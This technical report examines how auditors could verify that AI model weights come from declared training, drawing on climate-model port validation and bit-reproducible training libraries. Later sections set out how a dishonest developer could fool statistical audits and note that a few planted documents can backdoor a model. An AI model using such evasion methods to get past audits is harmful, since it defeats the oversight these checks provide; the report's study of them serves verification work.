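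Differences between companies that serve the same open model can be even larger. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, cite a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GLM-4.6 scored from roughly 0 to 85 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the provider. They suggest that hardware explains much of this kind of variation. That seems unlikely for the lowest scores, because the questions have four answer options and random guessing would score about 25 percent. A score near zero probably means the provider's setup was broken.

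### Which chips trained which models

A verifier who wants to replay or emulate a training run has to know what hardware the developer used, and developers often don't say. Ríos and colleagues looked at the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in early May 2026. They found no sign of the chips used in training for more than 40 percent of the models, and signs of NVIDIA hardware for about 41 percent (1,581 of the 3,876 models in their final count).

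The survey used a program to search each model's description page, research paper and code for keywords, and a language model to judge unclear cases. The word "CUDA", the name of NVIDIA's programming platform, alone counted as strong evidence of NVIDIA chips. But code can mention CUDA only because it runs the finished model on NVIDIA GPUs, and PyTorch programs also use the word when they run on AMD chips. The true share of models with usable information about training hardware could therefore be lower than the survey suggests. The search also didn't cover some chipmakers, such as Cerebras.

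Information about closed models is just as scarce. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38 percent of them, and some of those entries come from sources other than the developer. Public reports link Anthropic and OpenAI to NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, but neither company says which chips trained which model. An auditor could require this information under a confidentiality agreement, so the lack of public disclosure is a bigger obstacle for independent researchers than for a regulator with legal powers.

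Even developers who name a chipmaker rarely give the other details needed for an exact replay. Runs that mix chips from different vendors require a more detailed record. Amazon trained its Nova Pro model on both Trainium and NVIDIA hardware, and DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of NVIDIA and Huawei chips, according to press reports. DeepSeek's deterministic kernels could make each part of such a run repeatable on the chips that first ran it, but a verifier would still have to know which vendor's chips ran each part.

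## How climate science and other fields check results across machines

Climate modellers had to check results across machines long before AI developers did. A climate model calculates the state of the air, oceans, land and ice in short time steps, each building on the last. Small differences grow quickly because the atmosphere is chaotic. *Replicability of the EC-Earth3 Earth system model* (Massonnet, Ménégoz and colleagues, 2020) gives a doubling time of two to three days. Moving a model to a new computer, called porting, changes the rounding and soon changes every number in the output. The simulated weather on a given day will differ, but the long-run averages that make up the climate should stay the same.

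Developers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) used to check a climate model that had been moved to a new machine by simulating about 400 years there and comparing the results with those from a trusted machine. A senior climate scientist then decided whether to approve the moved model. In *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015) criticise this procedure for taking too much computing time and being largely subjective.

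### Comparing how fast runs separate

Rosinski and Williamson proposed a check that needs much less computing in *The accumulation of rounding errors and port validation for global atmospheric models* (1997). The modeller runs the model twice on a trusted machine, the second time with a tiny change to the starting temperatures, and records how fast the two runs separate. The modeller then runs the model on the new machine. The port passes if this run separates from the original trusted run no faster than the run with the tiny change did. NCAR recommends a change of 10⁻¹⁴ in its user help page, *How do I verify that my port of the CCM to machine X*.

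This only works if differences grow smoothly, and NCAR had to edit its code to ensure that. The part of the climate model that simulates lakes compared the density of neighbouring layers of water and acted on the result. When two layers were almost equally dense, a rounding difference could change the outcome, so the developers added a margin of 0.0001 to the comparison. Rounding differences can similarly change which experts a mixture-of-experts language model chooses for a token.

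NCAR later gave examples of good and bad ports for a model that joined the atmosphere to the ocean, land and ice. The test caught an accidental change to greenhouse gas concentrations and a 15 percent increase in a diffusion setting. It missed a deliberate change to mixing in the ocean, because the ocean and atmosphere exchanged data only once a simulated day. By the time the change reached the atmosphere, rounding differences had grown to their maximum size and hid it. An auditor who replays too long a stretch of training could miss a false step in the same way.

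The test stopped working when NCAR introduced CAM5, a new version of its atmosphere model. Some of CAM5's formulas magnify small changes so strongly that even a correct port exceeds the limits within the first few time steps. For the older version, a failure reliably indicates a problem, but a pass doesn't prove that the port is right, according to NCAR's *Port Validation for CAM with the cam4 physics package*.

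### The ensemble consistency test

Baker and colleagues replaced the 400-year simulations with a statistical test of whether two machines produce the same climate. Their model, the Community Earth System Model (CESM), had about 1.5 million lines of code at the time. The test works as follows:

1. On a trusted machine, the developers simulate one year 151 times. The runs differ only in random changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ to the starting air temperatures. Modellers call such a set of runs an ensemble.
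2. For each run, they average 120 variables, such as rainfall and cloud cover, over the year and the whole globe.
3. Many of these averages rise and fall together, so the developers use principal component analysis to convert them into uncorrelated combinations, called components. They keep the 50 components that vary most and calculate the standard deviation of each across the ensemble.
4. On the new machine, a user simulates the year three times and calculates the same 50 components for each run.
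5. A component counts against the machine if it lies more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean in at least two of the three runs. The machine fails if three or more components do so.

A stricter rule would reject machines that run the model correctly. If a component follows a normal distribution, it has a 4.6 percent chance of falling outside two standard deviations, so a correct run will have, on average, two or three such components out of 50. The chance that the same component falls outside in at least two of three runs is only 0.6 percent. If the components are also independent, the chance that this happens to three or more of the 50 is about 0.35 percent. Baker and colleagues chose the rule by simulation to give a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent.

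Combining the variables also helps the test detect unusual relationships between them. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a run with heavy rain and no clouds. Each value might be normal by itself, but the combination would be very strange.

In trials, all five changes that should only have affected rounding passed, including two different compilers. Ten of eleven changes to the model's physics failed, nine of them with at least 24 components outside the limits. The one that passed was a change to horizontal diffusion, which mainly affects small-scale patterns and extremes that disappear in a global yearly average. The test also found real errors. The supercomputer Mira failed an early version, and the developers traced the failure to a bug in the cloud code that appeared only on machines that store the bytes of a number in the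 opposite order.

Some of the other failures were harder to interpret. Of nine machine setups that NCAR supported, Mira, Blue Waters and Eos failed narrowly, with four or five components outside the limits. Edison passed, although it was the same type of Cray computer as Eos and used the same make of compiler. Baker and colleagues repeated the test seven more times on both Mira and Blue Waters and got a mixture of passes and failures.

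Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) report in *Nine time steps* that fused multiply-add caused the failures on Mira, which passed with those instructions turned off. They found the same effect on a cluster in Colorado, where 77 percent of tests failed with fused multiply-add and none failed without it. Fusing a multiplication and an addition is a legitimate way to calculate, but the ensemble did not cover the resulting differences because its members had all used the same arithmetic and differed only in their starting temperatures. The group had already begun to build ensembles from runs with three different compilers, and recommended 300 or 453 members. An AI auditor would similarly need to include runs from every kind of chip and software that an honest developer might use.

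### Nine time steps instead of a year

Milroy and colleagues then shortened each simulation from a year to nine time steps, or about five simulated hours. By the ninth step, most variables differed between runs by a measurable but still limited amount. Many modellers had thought such short runs wouldn't work because differences grow so fast in CAM5. Each run took about one-seventieth of the computing time of a year-long one, so the full ensemble of 350 runs took about as much as five one-year simulations.

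Price-Broncucia and colleagues chose the size of the ensemble by experiment. They repeatedly drew some of 801 runs to form an ensemble and tested 30 of the others against it, in all 4,060 possible groups of three. The runs differed only in their starting temperatures, so any failure was a false alarm. The smallest ensemble with a typical false alarm rate below 0.5 percent and consistent results had 350 members. A smaller ensemble makes the limits less precise. The researchers explain that it also tends to overestimate the spread of the components that vary most and underestimate it for those that vary least, which causes both missed errors and false alarms.

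The short test and the one-year test agreed on most changes, but they detect different things. Each percentage below is the share of three-run tests that failed.

| Change to the model | One-year test | Nine-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Different random number generator in the radiation code | 4.7 | 99.4 |
| Horizontal diffusion reduced by 10 percent | 33.0 | 100 |
| Bare glacier ice reflects no light | 12.8 | 96.3 |
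| No surface north of 57° N reflects light | 41.6 | 0.1 |
| Soil drainage setting increased 10,000-fold | 30.7 | 0.1 |

The new random number generator shouldn't affect the climate, so the short test was too sensitive in flagging it. The test missed the error in the far north because the simulations began on 1 January, when that region gets almost no sunlight. It missed the drainage error because five hours is too short for a change deep in the soil to reach the air. Milroy and colleagues designed these two errors to pass the short test. Even with advice from climate scientists and software engineers, they had to try many changes to find any that did.

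E3SM, another US climate modelling project, found a similar advantage in short tests when it varied one setting by different amounts. A test comparing results after one time step detected a change of 10⁻⁸. A test with 300 time steps needed a change of 0.001, and one comparing 30 simulations of about a year needed 0.02. Short comparisons are much more sensitive to errors that act immediately, because chaos has had less time to mask them.

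### When the climate really did change

EC-Earth is a climate model that a group of European institutions share. Massonnet and colleagues ran two versions of it on a Cray computer in Reading and an IBM computer in Barcelona. On each machine they simulated 20 years five times, starting each run from slightly different sea temperatures. For each of 13 variables, they measured how far each run was from observations and tested whether the five distances from each machine could come from the same distribution.

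For the older version, EC-Earth 3.1, four of the 13 variables differed significantly. At the 5 percent significance level the researchers used, chance would produce fewer than one on average, although the variables aren't independent. The largest differences were in sea ice and sea surface temperature. The researchers traced them to the ocean around Antarctica, where the water's saltiness already differed after one simulated day. They suspect a bug in the code for river water entering the sea, where an array may have had no declared starting values, so each compiler filled it with its own. They did not confirm this, but they could never run version 3.1 with a setting that stops the program at errors such as division by zero. The newer version showed no significant differences.

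Before these tests, the modellers had run each version twice on one machine and got bitwise identical results, so checking run-to-run determinism did not reveal the problem. An auditor with an identical machine would have approved the faulty run, and would have been right that the record was genuine. Only a run on a different machine showed that the result depended on something the modellers had not intended.

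The newer version's pass is weaker evidence than the older version's failure. With five runs on each machine, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the averages are at least two standard deviations apart. Massonnet and colleagues cite a study of a French climate model that needed about 70 simulated years to compare surface pressure and rainfall reliably. They recommend assuming, until a test shows otherwise, that a climate model will not give the same results on a new machine.

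### Fixed tolerances and exact codes

Other scientific programs compare each result with a reference value and allow a fixed difference. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) show in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility* that ordinary rounding can exceed these limits. Some tests of CP2K, a quantum chemistry program, allow a difference of only 10⁻¹⁴ in quantities such as energy. When the researchers shuffled a million random numbers and added them again in double precision, the total changed by as much as 4 × 10⁻¹³.

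They also tested the common assumption that such differences follow a normal distribution by adding lists of a million numbers many thousands of times on GPUs. The differences were close to normal when groups of threads first added their own numbers in a fixed order and then combined the totals with atomic additions. They were not close to normal when every number was added atomically, and the researchers couldn't explain why because NVIDIA doesn't publish how its chips schedule threads. The average and spread of the differences also varied between GPU models. An auditor who sets a limit at two or three standard deviations should therefore measure how often honest runs exceed it, rather than assume the normal distribution's rate.

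The researchers also compared ways to fix the order of addition. On an ordinary processor, they made each thread wait its turn to add, and ten repeated sums then gave the same total instead of five different ones. On a GPU, they had each group of threads add its numbers in pairs, and the last group to finish added the group totals in a set order. Another option is a summation method whose result does not depend on the order. In lecture slides on parallel computing, Nakano describes a version that stores each number as several 64-bit integers.

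Climate modellers compare outputs exactly where they can. CESM gives bitwise identical output on the same machine with the same number of processors, so its developers need statistical tests only when a code change alters the output. EC-Earth's developers consider bitwise identical results generally infeasible across different machines and require only that the results be statistically indistinguishable.

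Few measurements show how much exact reproducibility slows these models. When Massonnet and colleagues made the compiler follow every rule of the IEEE 754 standard, running time increased by only 3.6 percent on one machine and 3.9 percent on the other. That setting does not control the order in which processors combine their results, so matching every bit between machines would probably slow a model more. Massonnet and colleagues write that full control over the order of operations slows a model dramatically.

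Smaller programs, such as flight software, can give exactly the same results on different processors. *Ensuring Numerical Reproducibility for Model-Based Software Engineering* (Arregi, Schriever and colleagues, 2019) presents guidelines that gave bit-identical results on a development computer and the target processor, even for elementary mathematical functions, for which maths libraries often give different results. Such guidelines are harder to enforce in a climate model or a training framework, which depends on far more outside code.

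### Using the climate tests in an AI audit

No developer could afford to train a frontier model 151 times to measure how much honest runs vary. Repeating short segments is more realistic. An ensemble of 350 runs of nine steps each takes 3,150 training steps, or 3.7 percent of an 85,000-step run. But it would measure the variation at only one point in training, and the experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest that the same disturbance has different effects at different stages. Ensembles at ten points would take 37 percent as many steps as the full run. The climate method needs more runs than variables, so an auditor could use fewer runs by tracking fewer quantities, but would then be less likely to notice a change.

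The method of Rosinski and Williamson takes much less computation. The auditor would replay a segment twice, once with a tiny change to the starting weights, and compare the gap between the two replays with the gap between replay and record. This probably works less well for training than for atmospheric models, because a different chip adds new rounding errors at every step, while the tiny change happens only once. If differences double at each step, the first error outgrows the later ones and the two gaps are about equal. But if differences grow by only 1 percent per step, a single error reaches 2.7 times its original size after 100 steps, while equally small new errors at every step could add up to 170 times the original size of one error. The auditor would then reject an honest record. To avoid this, the auditor could make a small random change at every step, or replay the segment on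 two types of chip and use the gap between them as the limit.

A climate modeller wants to know whether two machines produce the same climate, even if the simulated weather differs, whereas an auditor wants to know whether a particular set of weights came from the declared data and code. A run with a different recipe, like Google's repeat of Olmo 3 7B, could pass a test based on summary statistics. Comparing the weights after a few steps gives better evidence.

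The biggest problem with applying these tests to AI developers is that climate modellers can assume everyone is honest. Price-Broncucia and colleagues report that it is very difficult to find a change to the atmosphere model that doesn't also affect the global averages, unless someone contrives it. This is reassuring about accidental bugs, but a dishonest developer would contrive such a change. The one-year test reduces about 65 million yearly averages, one for each variable at each grid point, to 120 global averages and then to 50 components. Any change that doesn't affect those 50 numbers will pass. Milroy and colleagues found two errors that passed their short test, and a developer with more money at stake could search for much longer. The false alarm rate of 0.5 percent applies only to honest runs, so it doesn't show how likely the test is to catch a cheat.

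A dishonest developer could also choose which runs to submit. With fused multiply-add on the Colorado cluster, 23 percent of three-run tests passed. A developer who tried ten independent sets of three runs and submitted the best would have a 92 percent chance of passing. If the developer also supplied the reference ensemble, it could include unusually varied runs to widen the limits.

An auditor can prevent some of this by building the ensemble independently and running the test simulations on trusted hardware. The auditor could also keep the measured quantities secret until the developer has committed to its checkpoints, or compare random combinations of weights, so that the developer wouldn't know which numbers to leave unchanged. None of these steps stops a developer from making a change that is smaller, in every direction, than the spread among honest runs, and over thousands of steps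 such changes might add up to a meaningful one.

Failures also have milder consequences in climate science. When a new version of CESM fails on one of the supported machines, the developers delay its release and investigate. When one compiler version failed with 38 components outside the limits, they stopped using it instead of searching 1.5 million lines of code for the cause. An AI developer that failed an audit might face a penalty or an accusation of breaking a treaty. A statistical failure would therefore need a second check, such as an exact replay on the original type of chip, before anyone treated it as proof of cheating.

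## Training runs built to match bit for bit on different hardware

With ordinary training software, even the original developers often can't repeat a long run exactly. The Allen Institute for AI retrained the first 37,000 steps of its OLMo 2 1B model from the same starting weights, and *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* warns users that the new checkpoints "aren't identical to the original run". In 2026 two groups described training software that is meant to give the same bits on different makes of chip. These groups restrict the arithmetic so that one chip doesn't have to imitate another's, as it does in the method of Badash and colleagues.

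### One set of rules for every chip

OPEN-1B, the model by Donaghy and colleagues, comes from Gensyn, a company building a market in which anyone can sell computing power. Gensyn can't trust the sellers, so it wants to check their work by repeating it. Gensyn's *Verde* (2025) presents a way to settle disputes about such work, along with RepOps, a library of reproducible operations. That first version of RepOps gave matching results only for programs that ran on a single GPU. OPEN-1B extends the method to a cluster of 48 NVIDIA H100s.

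When chips disagree about an operation, RepOps picks one way of doing it that every supported chip can follow, even if some of them have a faster way:

- RepOps adds the numbers in every sum in one fixed order on all hardware.
- It always multiplies and adds in two separate steps, never in one fused operation.
- It replaces subnormals with zero on every chip, as Apple's GPUs already do.
- It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The thousandth number is therefore the same on any chip, however many parallel lanes share the work.
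- To divide by a whole number, a processor rounds the exact quotient, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal. The results can differ in the last bit unless the divisor is a power of two. RepOps multiplies by the same stored reciprocal everywhere.

Using integers removes some of the rounding. Most of OPEN-1B's layers multiply 8-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers. The longest such sum in the forward pass has 5,632 products and can't total more than about 92 million, while a 32-bit integer can hold 2.1 billion. These sums need no rounding, so the order in which a tensor core adds the products doesn't affect the result. In the backward pass through attention, where other software often uses atomic additions, RepOps keeps one of the running totals as a 64-bit fixed-point number, which is a whole number of very small units. According to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek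 instead solved this problem for V4 by having each GPU core add into its own buffer, then adding up the buffers in a fixed order.

The training data also has to arrive in the same order on any cluster. OPEN-1B's data loader defines one sequence of text windows, each 4,097 tokens long, before it assigns any of them to a GPU. Random generators with fixed seeds choose the source of the next document and shuffle the documents within each source. In a cluster of 48 GPUs, GPU 5 reads windows 5, 53, 101 and so on. In a cluster of 24, it would read windows 5, 29, 53 and so on, but the whole batch would contain the same text.

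### Replaying a cluster's step on one device

After each GPU has calculated its gradients, the cluster has to add them all up. NVIDIA's communication library chooses the order of these additions according to the cluster's layout. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on one device, the total agreed with the library's to about one part in 10¹¹, but the bits were different. They therefore wrote their own communication routines. The eight GPUs in a node first exchange pieces of their gradients without adding anything, and each GPU then adds up the eight versions of its piece in a fixed order. Between nodes, the software adds in pairs. For six nodes, A to F, the order is

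((A + B) + (C + D)) + (E + F)

For most of the run, one training step used 288 small batches of four text sequences, six batches for each GPU. An auditor with a single device can repeat the step as follows:

1. The auditor loads the weights and optimizer state from before the step and rebuilds its batches from the data sequence.
2. The device plays the part of the first GPU. It calculates the gradients for that GPU's six batches one after another and adds them up.
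3. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in the node, adding each result to a running total in the cluster's order.
4. It works through the remaining nodes and combines their totals in the order shown above. It merges two totals as soon as both are ready, so it doesn't have to keep all six.
5. It updates the weights and compares the hash of the result with the published one.

This method requires the auditor to know and copy the original cluster's layout, because training the same model on a different number of GPUs might group the gradients differently and produce different bits.

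The single device has to do the work of all 48 GPUs. At the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured on one node, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and about 2.4 years for the whole run. They want many volunteers to share the job. The published hashes cover every step, but the released checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so checking the last step before a checkpoint means replaying the 99 steps before it too. If 810 volunteers each replayed one 100-step stretch on an H100, they could cover the whole run in about two days. Most stretches would take about one day, but those near the end would take about two because their steps used twice as many tokens. One stretch would take far longer on a laptop.

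### The cost of OPEN-1B

The run processed 400 billion tokens on six nodes of eight GPUs in 29.5 days, including about 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems. It had seven segments. Each new segment started from an earlier checkpoint, and the developers used the hashes of the repeated steps to validate the restart.

They also measured how fast the same model would train with standard PyTorch in BF16:

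| Software | Tokens per second, one node | Times slower than PyTorch | Tokens per second, six nodes | Times slower than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch, BF16 | 288,000 | 1 | 1,136,000 | 1 |
| RepOps, 8-bit integers (used for OPEN-1B) | 42,100 | 6.8 | 217,500 | 5.2 |
| RepOps, BF16 | 23,600 | 12.2 | 129,100 | 8.8 |

The gap is smaller on six nodes mainly because the cluster's slow network slowed PyTorch more. A cluster with a faster network would probably show a larger gap.

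These speeds exclude the time spent on hashing. The real run calculated hashes at every step, which took about 6 seconds per step, or a fifth of the running time on six nodes. With hashing, it processed 169,400 tokens per second. PyTorch without hashing was 6.7 times as fast and could have done the whole run in about four days. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of the hashing time by calculating the hashes on the GPUs instead of the host processors.

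Model quality also suffered. Donaghy and colleagues chose 8-bit integers because their reproducible BF16 version was so slow. By the end of training, the loss differed by about 0.2 nats from that of a BF16 run in PyTorch with the same recipe, and the PyTorch run presumably had the lower loss. The model also averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B averages 31.9, but OLMo 2 1B trained on ten times as many tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reproducibility.

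The need for reproducibility also limited how the engineers could fix problems. When training in narrow formats becomes unstable, developers often round numbers up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. OPEN-1B's optimizer would have needed a special random number generator for this. The engineers instead recalculated one of the rounding settings from the weights at every step, which took about 2 percent of the step time.

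### When a 4-bit sum is exact

CertiSum, the method of Rhyner and colleagues, makes sure that the sums are exact rather than fixing the order of addition, so every order and every chip gives the same answer.

In MXFP4, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, which is a power of two. For each row of a matrix, CertiSum sets a unit equal to half the smallest scale in the row, ignoring blocks that contain only zeros. Every number in the row is then a whole number of units, so the dot product of two rows is a sum of whole numbers. FP32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly.

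As a small example, suppose the first row contains 0.5 and 0.5 in a block with scale 1, and a 4 in a block with a larger scale. The matching numbers in the second row are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, all with scale 1. Both rows have a unit of 0.5, so the products are whole multiples of 0.25:

| Scale of the larger block | Products, in units of 0.25 | FP32 total, adding the small products first | FP32 total, starting with the large product |
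|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1, 1 and 128 | 130 | 130 |
| 1,048,576 | 1, 1 and 16,777,216 | 16,777,218 | 16,777,216 |

With the smaller scale, no addition needs rounding, so the order can't affect the result. With the larger scale, if the chip starts from the large product, adding the first 1 should give 16,777,217. FP32 can't represent that number, so the chip rounds the 1 away, then loses the second 1 in the same way.

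A sum is exact in any order if the absolute values of its products, counted in these units, total less than 2²⁴, because no partial sum can then reach that limit. Checking only the final answer isn't enough, because large terms can be rounded before they cancel. For example, the sum of 16,777,217 and −16,777,216 is 1, but a chip that first rounds 16,777,217 to FP32 returns 0.

The rule also requires the unit to be neither too small nor too large for FP32, and the tensor core to keep at least 24 significant bits while it lines up and adds the products. Rhyner and colleagues say that engineers should test the tensor core's precision for every kernel. The H100's dedicated FP8 instruction keeps only 13 bits after the binary point, which would be a problem for anyone who extended the method to 8-bit numbers on that chip.

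### Certifying a sum without repeating it

Adding up the absolute products for every output would take as much arithmetic as the matrix multiplication itself. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices involves almost 69 billion products. CertiSum instead records three statistics for each row while it converts the numbers to MXFP4: the sum of their absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of their squares (Q). For rows a and b, the total of the absolute products can't be larger than any of these three numbers:

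L(a) × M(b), M(a) × L(b), √(Q(a) × Q(b))

In the example with scale 8, the rows are (1, 1, 64) and (1, 1, 2) in whole units. The three limits are 66 × 2 = 132, 64 × 4 = 256 and √(4,098 × 6) ≈ 157. The smallest limit, 132, is close to the true total of 130. It is also far below 2²⁴, so CertiSum can accept the chip's own answer. For two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, 8,192 sets of statistics are enough to test all 16.8 million outputs.

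If this test fails, CertiSum can calculate the same limits for each block of 32 numbers and add them up, which gives a tighter result. It can also run the matrix multiplication again with all the minus signs removed, which measures the total almost directly. CertiSum recomputes any sum that fails every test, although the sum may still be correct. It can split the sum into pieces short enough to pass and combine them as integers, or add the products in FP64, which has room for 53 bits. If neither is safe, it uses a long integer made of eighteen 32-bit parts. Each method rounds only when it converts the finished sum to the output format.

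When Rhyner and colleagues trained on educational web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2 percent of matrix outputs. That figure understates how much exactness slows training, because CertiSum sends attention and nearly all of the weight-gradient calculations straight to slower exact kernels without trying to certify them. These kernels did between 46 and 68 percent of the matrix arithmetic in a training step. CertiSum had to repair fewer than 1 percent of the outputs it did try to certify.

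Exact addition gives matching results only if the machines add the same numbers. CertiSum therefore assigns numbers to blocks by their position in the complete matrix. If each GPU formed its own blocks, moving from two GPUs to four could group a number with different neighbours and change its scale. In attention, the usual method rescales its totals whenever it finds a new largest score, so the rescaling depends on the order in which it processes the text. CertiSum instead uses a reference value that doesn't depend on that order. For some functions outside the matrix multiplications, both makes of chip use the same lookup tables.

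### CertiSum on AMD and NVIDIA chips

Rhyner and colleagues also trained the model with CertiSum in their 200-step comparison of AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, first on one GPU of each type and then on four. This time the losses were bitwise identical at every step, on both web text and computer code. Fingerprints of the training state also matched at each step, as did the hashes of the final weights and optimizer states.

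The four-GPU runs in this comparison were an easy case because they divided up the outputs and never split a sum between GPUs. The test that changed the layout every 40 steps did split sums, and CertiSum still matched an uninterrupted run on one GPU at all 200 steps, but that test used only AMD chips. The evidence therefore covers changing vendors and changing how GPUs share a sum, but not both at once. Mathematically, the combination should work as long as the kernels meet their conditions.

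To measure the slowdown, the researchers compared CertiSum with a version of their software that had the same structure but allowed rounding. They did all the timings on AMD chips, with three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. CertiSum added 11.8 to 60.5 percent to the step time at the larger input shapes, with 16,384 tokens per step (or per GPU in one layout), and 15.4 to 77.3 percent at smaller shapes. Steps on computer code took 16 to 22 percent longer than steps on web text.

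Four-bit arithmetic is fast enough to make up for much of this slowdown. At the larger shapes, CertiSum took between 0.81 and 1.00 times as long as the faster of two ordinary BF16 programs, and between 0.59 and 0.89 times as long as deterministic BF16. When the inputs were small and several GPUs shared each layer, it was 5 to 36 percent slower than ordinary BF16. A developer that trains in BF16 could often switch to CertiSum without losing speed, provided MXFP4 gives a good enough model. A developer that already trains in MXFP4 would see the full slowdown.

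### RepDL and other methods

*RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research library that fixes the order of addition, as RepOps does, and also requires correct rounding. Correct rounding means that every basic function, including exponentials and logarithms, returns the representable number closest to the exact answer. Only one number is closest, except in ties, which a standard rule settles, so every chip must return the same result.

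By default, RepDL computes each sum by adding its numbers one after another. Xie, Zhang and Chen point out that this can still use a GPU's many cores, because a layer usually has enough separate sums for each core to work on its own. One layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 has 802,816 sums for a single image, while an A100 has 6,912 cores. Adding in this order has the largest error bound of the common methods, so RepDL gives up some accuracy in long sums for a simple rule that is easy to repeat.

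RepDL allows fused multiply-add, which RepOps forbids. Each library can produce consistent results across chips, but a run made with one would not match a replay made with the other. An auditor needs the developer's library or another program that follows exactly the same rules.

So far RepDL is a research tool. The example in Microsoft's *RepDL* code trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and the documentation gives the hashes it should print on any device. The library covers only some of PyTorch's functions and works only in FP32, because chips don't follow a common standard for narrower formats. Xie, Zhang and Chen describe the slowdown as mild but give no figure. A developer that normally trains in BF16 on tensor cores would probably lose much more speed by moving to FP32.

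This table lists these methods with others from a comparison by Rhyner and colleagues. EasyScale keeps training consistent when the number of GPUs changes, and ExBLAS is a library for exact sums in FP64.

| Method | Same bits in another layout | Same bits on another chip | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, deterministic mode | No | No | 2% more time |
| EasyScale | Yes, for copies of the model on different numbers of GPUs | Some NVIDIA GPUs | Under 1% more time, but 236% across GPU types |
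| Kernels by Zhang and colleagues | Yes, for different numbers of GPUs per layer | No | 22 to 63% more time |
| RepDL | Partly | Processors and GPUs, in FP32 | "Mild", no figure |
| RepOps, as used for OPEN-1B | The replay copies the original layout | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |
| ExBLAS | Sums only | Yes | Up to 16 times as long for a matrix multiplication |
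| CertiSum | Yes | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 | 11.8 to 60.5% more time at larger shapes |

The overheads are measured against different baselines, so small differences between them mean little. Repeating a run on the same hardware still clearly adds much less overhead than matching it on another chip. CertiSum is the only method here that matches a language model's training run on another chip without making training several times slower.

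The exact training kernel by phanerozoic has an open licence and supports BF16 and FP32, which are wider formats than those CertiSum supports. Its published tests used two kinds of NVIDIA card and split each sum 2, 4, 8 and 16 ways. Integer arithmetic can also make a trained model's outputs match on different hardware. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that does this for several models, including a large mixture-of-experts model. The software could help an auditor check a model's outputs, but it doesn't cover training.

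Software updates can undo any of these guarantees. Yang and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver sometimes finishes compiling a kernel when a program loads it, so a new driver can change the output bits even if the program stays the same. An auditor should therefore keep the compiled machine code as well as the source.

### How the two demonstrations compare

| | OPEN-1B | CertiSum |
|---|---|---|
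| Model in the main test | 1.6 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 8 billion parameters, starting from trained weights |
| Length | 80,957 steps, 400 billion tokens | 200 steps, 0.8 million tokens |
| Main number format | 8-bit integers | MXFP4 |
| Chips used for training | 48 NVIDIA H100s | One or four AMD MI350Xs or NVIDIA GB200s |
| Hardware that can replay it | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips, x86 and Arm processors | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 |
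| Step time compared with ordinary BF16 | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long | 0.81 to 1.00 times as long at larger shapes |

OPEN-1B is much stronger evidence than CertiSum that a complete pretraining run is possible under such rules. A typical OPEN-1B step processed nearly six times as many tokens as CertiSum's whole comparison between vendors. A test of 200 steps could easily miss a rare problem, such as an unusual batch that makes many sums fail certification.

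CertiSum has more direct evidence than OPEN-1B of a match between different chips, because its developers trained on both kinds of chip and compared the complete results. OPEN-1B was trained only on H100s. Rhyner and colleagues note that OPEN-1B's developers claim results match on any number of devices but report no replay on a different number. Outsiders can test this claim, since Gensyn has released the data, checkpoints, hashes and a program for replaying steps.

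CertiSum is also much faster than OPEN-1B relative to BF16, but this doesn't show that exact sums are inherently faster than a fixed order, because the two speed tests used different models and GPUs. OPEN-1B used only about 5 percent of its GPUs' theoretical speed, which suggests that better-optimized kernels could make it much faster. Its results also have to match on Apple chips and ordinary processors, while CertiSum's only had to match on two recent GPUs that both support MXFP4.

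RepOps is a proprietary library, which complicates an audit. A mistake or hidden change in the library's calculations could affect the training run and the replay in the same way, and the hashes would still match. A second implementation by an independent group would make a match more convincing, but that group would need to know the exact order of the additions in every sum.

Both methods would face new problems with the largest models. OPEN-1B's weights and optimizer state take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on many single machines. In the same formats, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 10 terabytes. Developers of such models also split individual layers among GPUs, which OPEN-1B's training did not involve. CertiSum can handle this kind of splitting, but its tests used at most four GPUs. Both demonstrations used dense models, but most leading developers now train mixture-of-experts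 models.

### What an exact match proves

If a replayed step gives the recorded hash, then the declared weights, data and code produce the recorded result. If auditors replay every step from the initial seed to the final checkpoint and all the hashes match, they know that the declared training produces the released weights. Because the match must be exact, there is no margin of error in which a developer could hide a change. This matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. A developer who secretly added such documents would fail the replay of the steps that used them, but auditors who replay only a sample of steps could miss them.

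An exact match doesn't prove that the declared data is harmless. OPEN-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents from public sources, and if someone had planted a backdoor in one of those sources, the replay would reproduce it. Knowing which documents a model was trained on doesn't show what it learned from them, so Donaghy and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present. But if researchers later find a problem in one of the documents, they can tell whether the model was trained on it and at which step.

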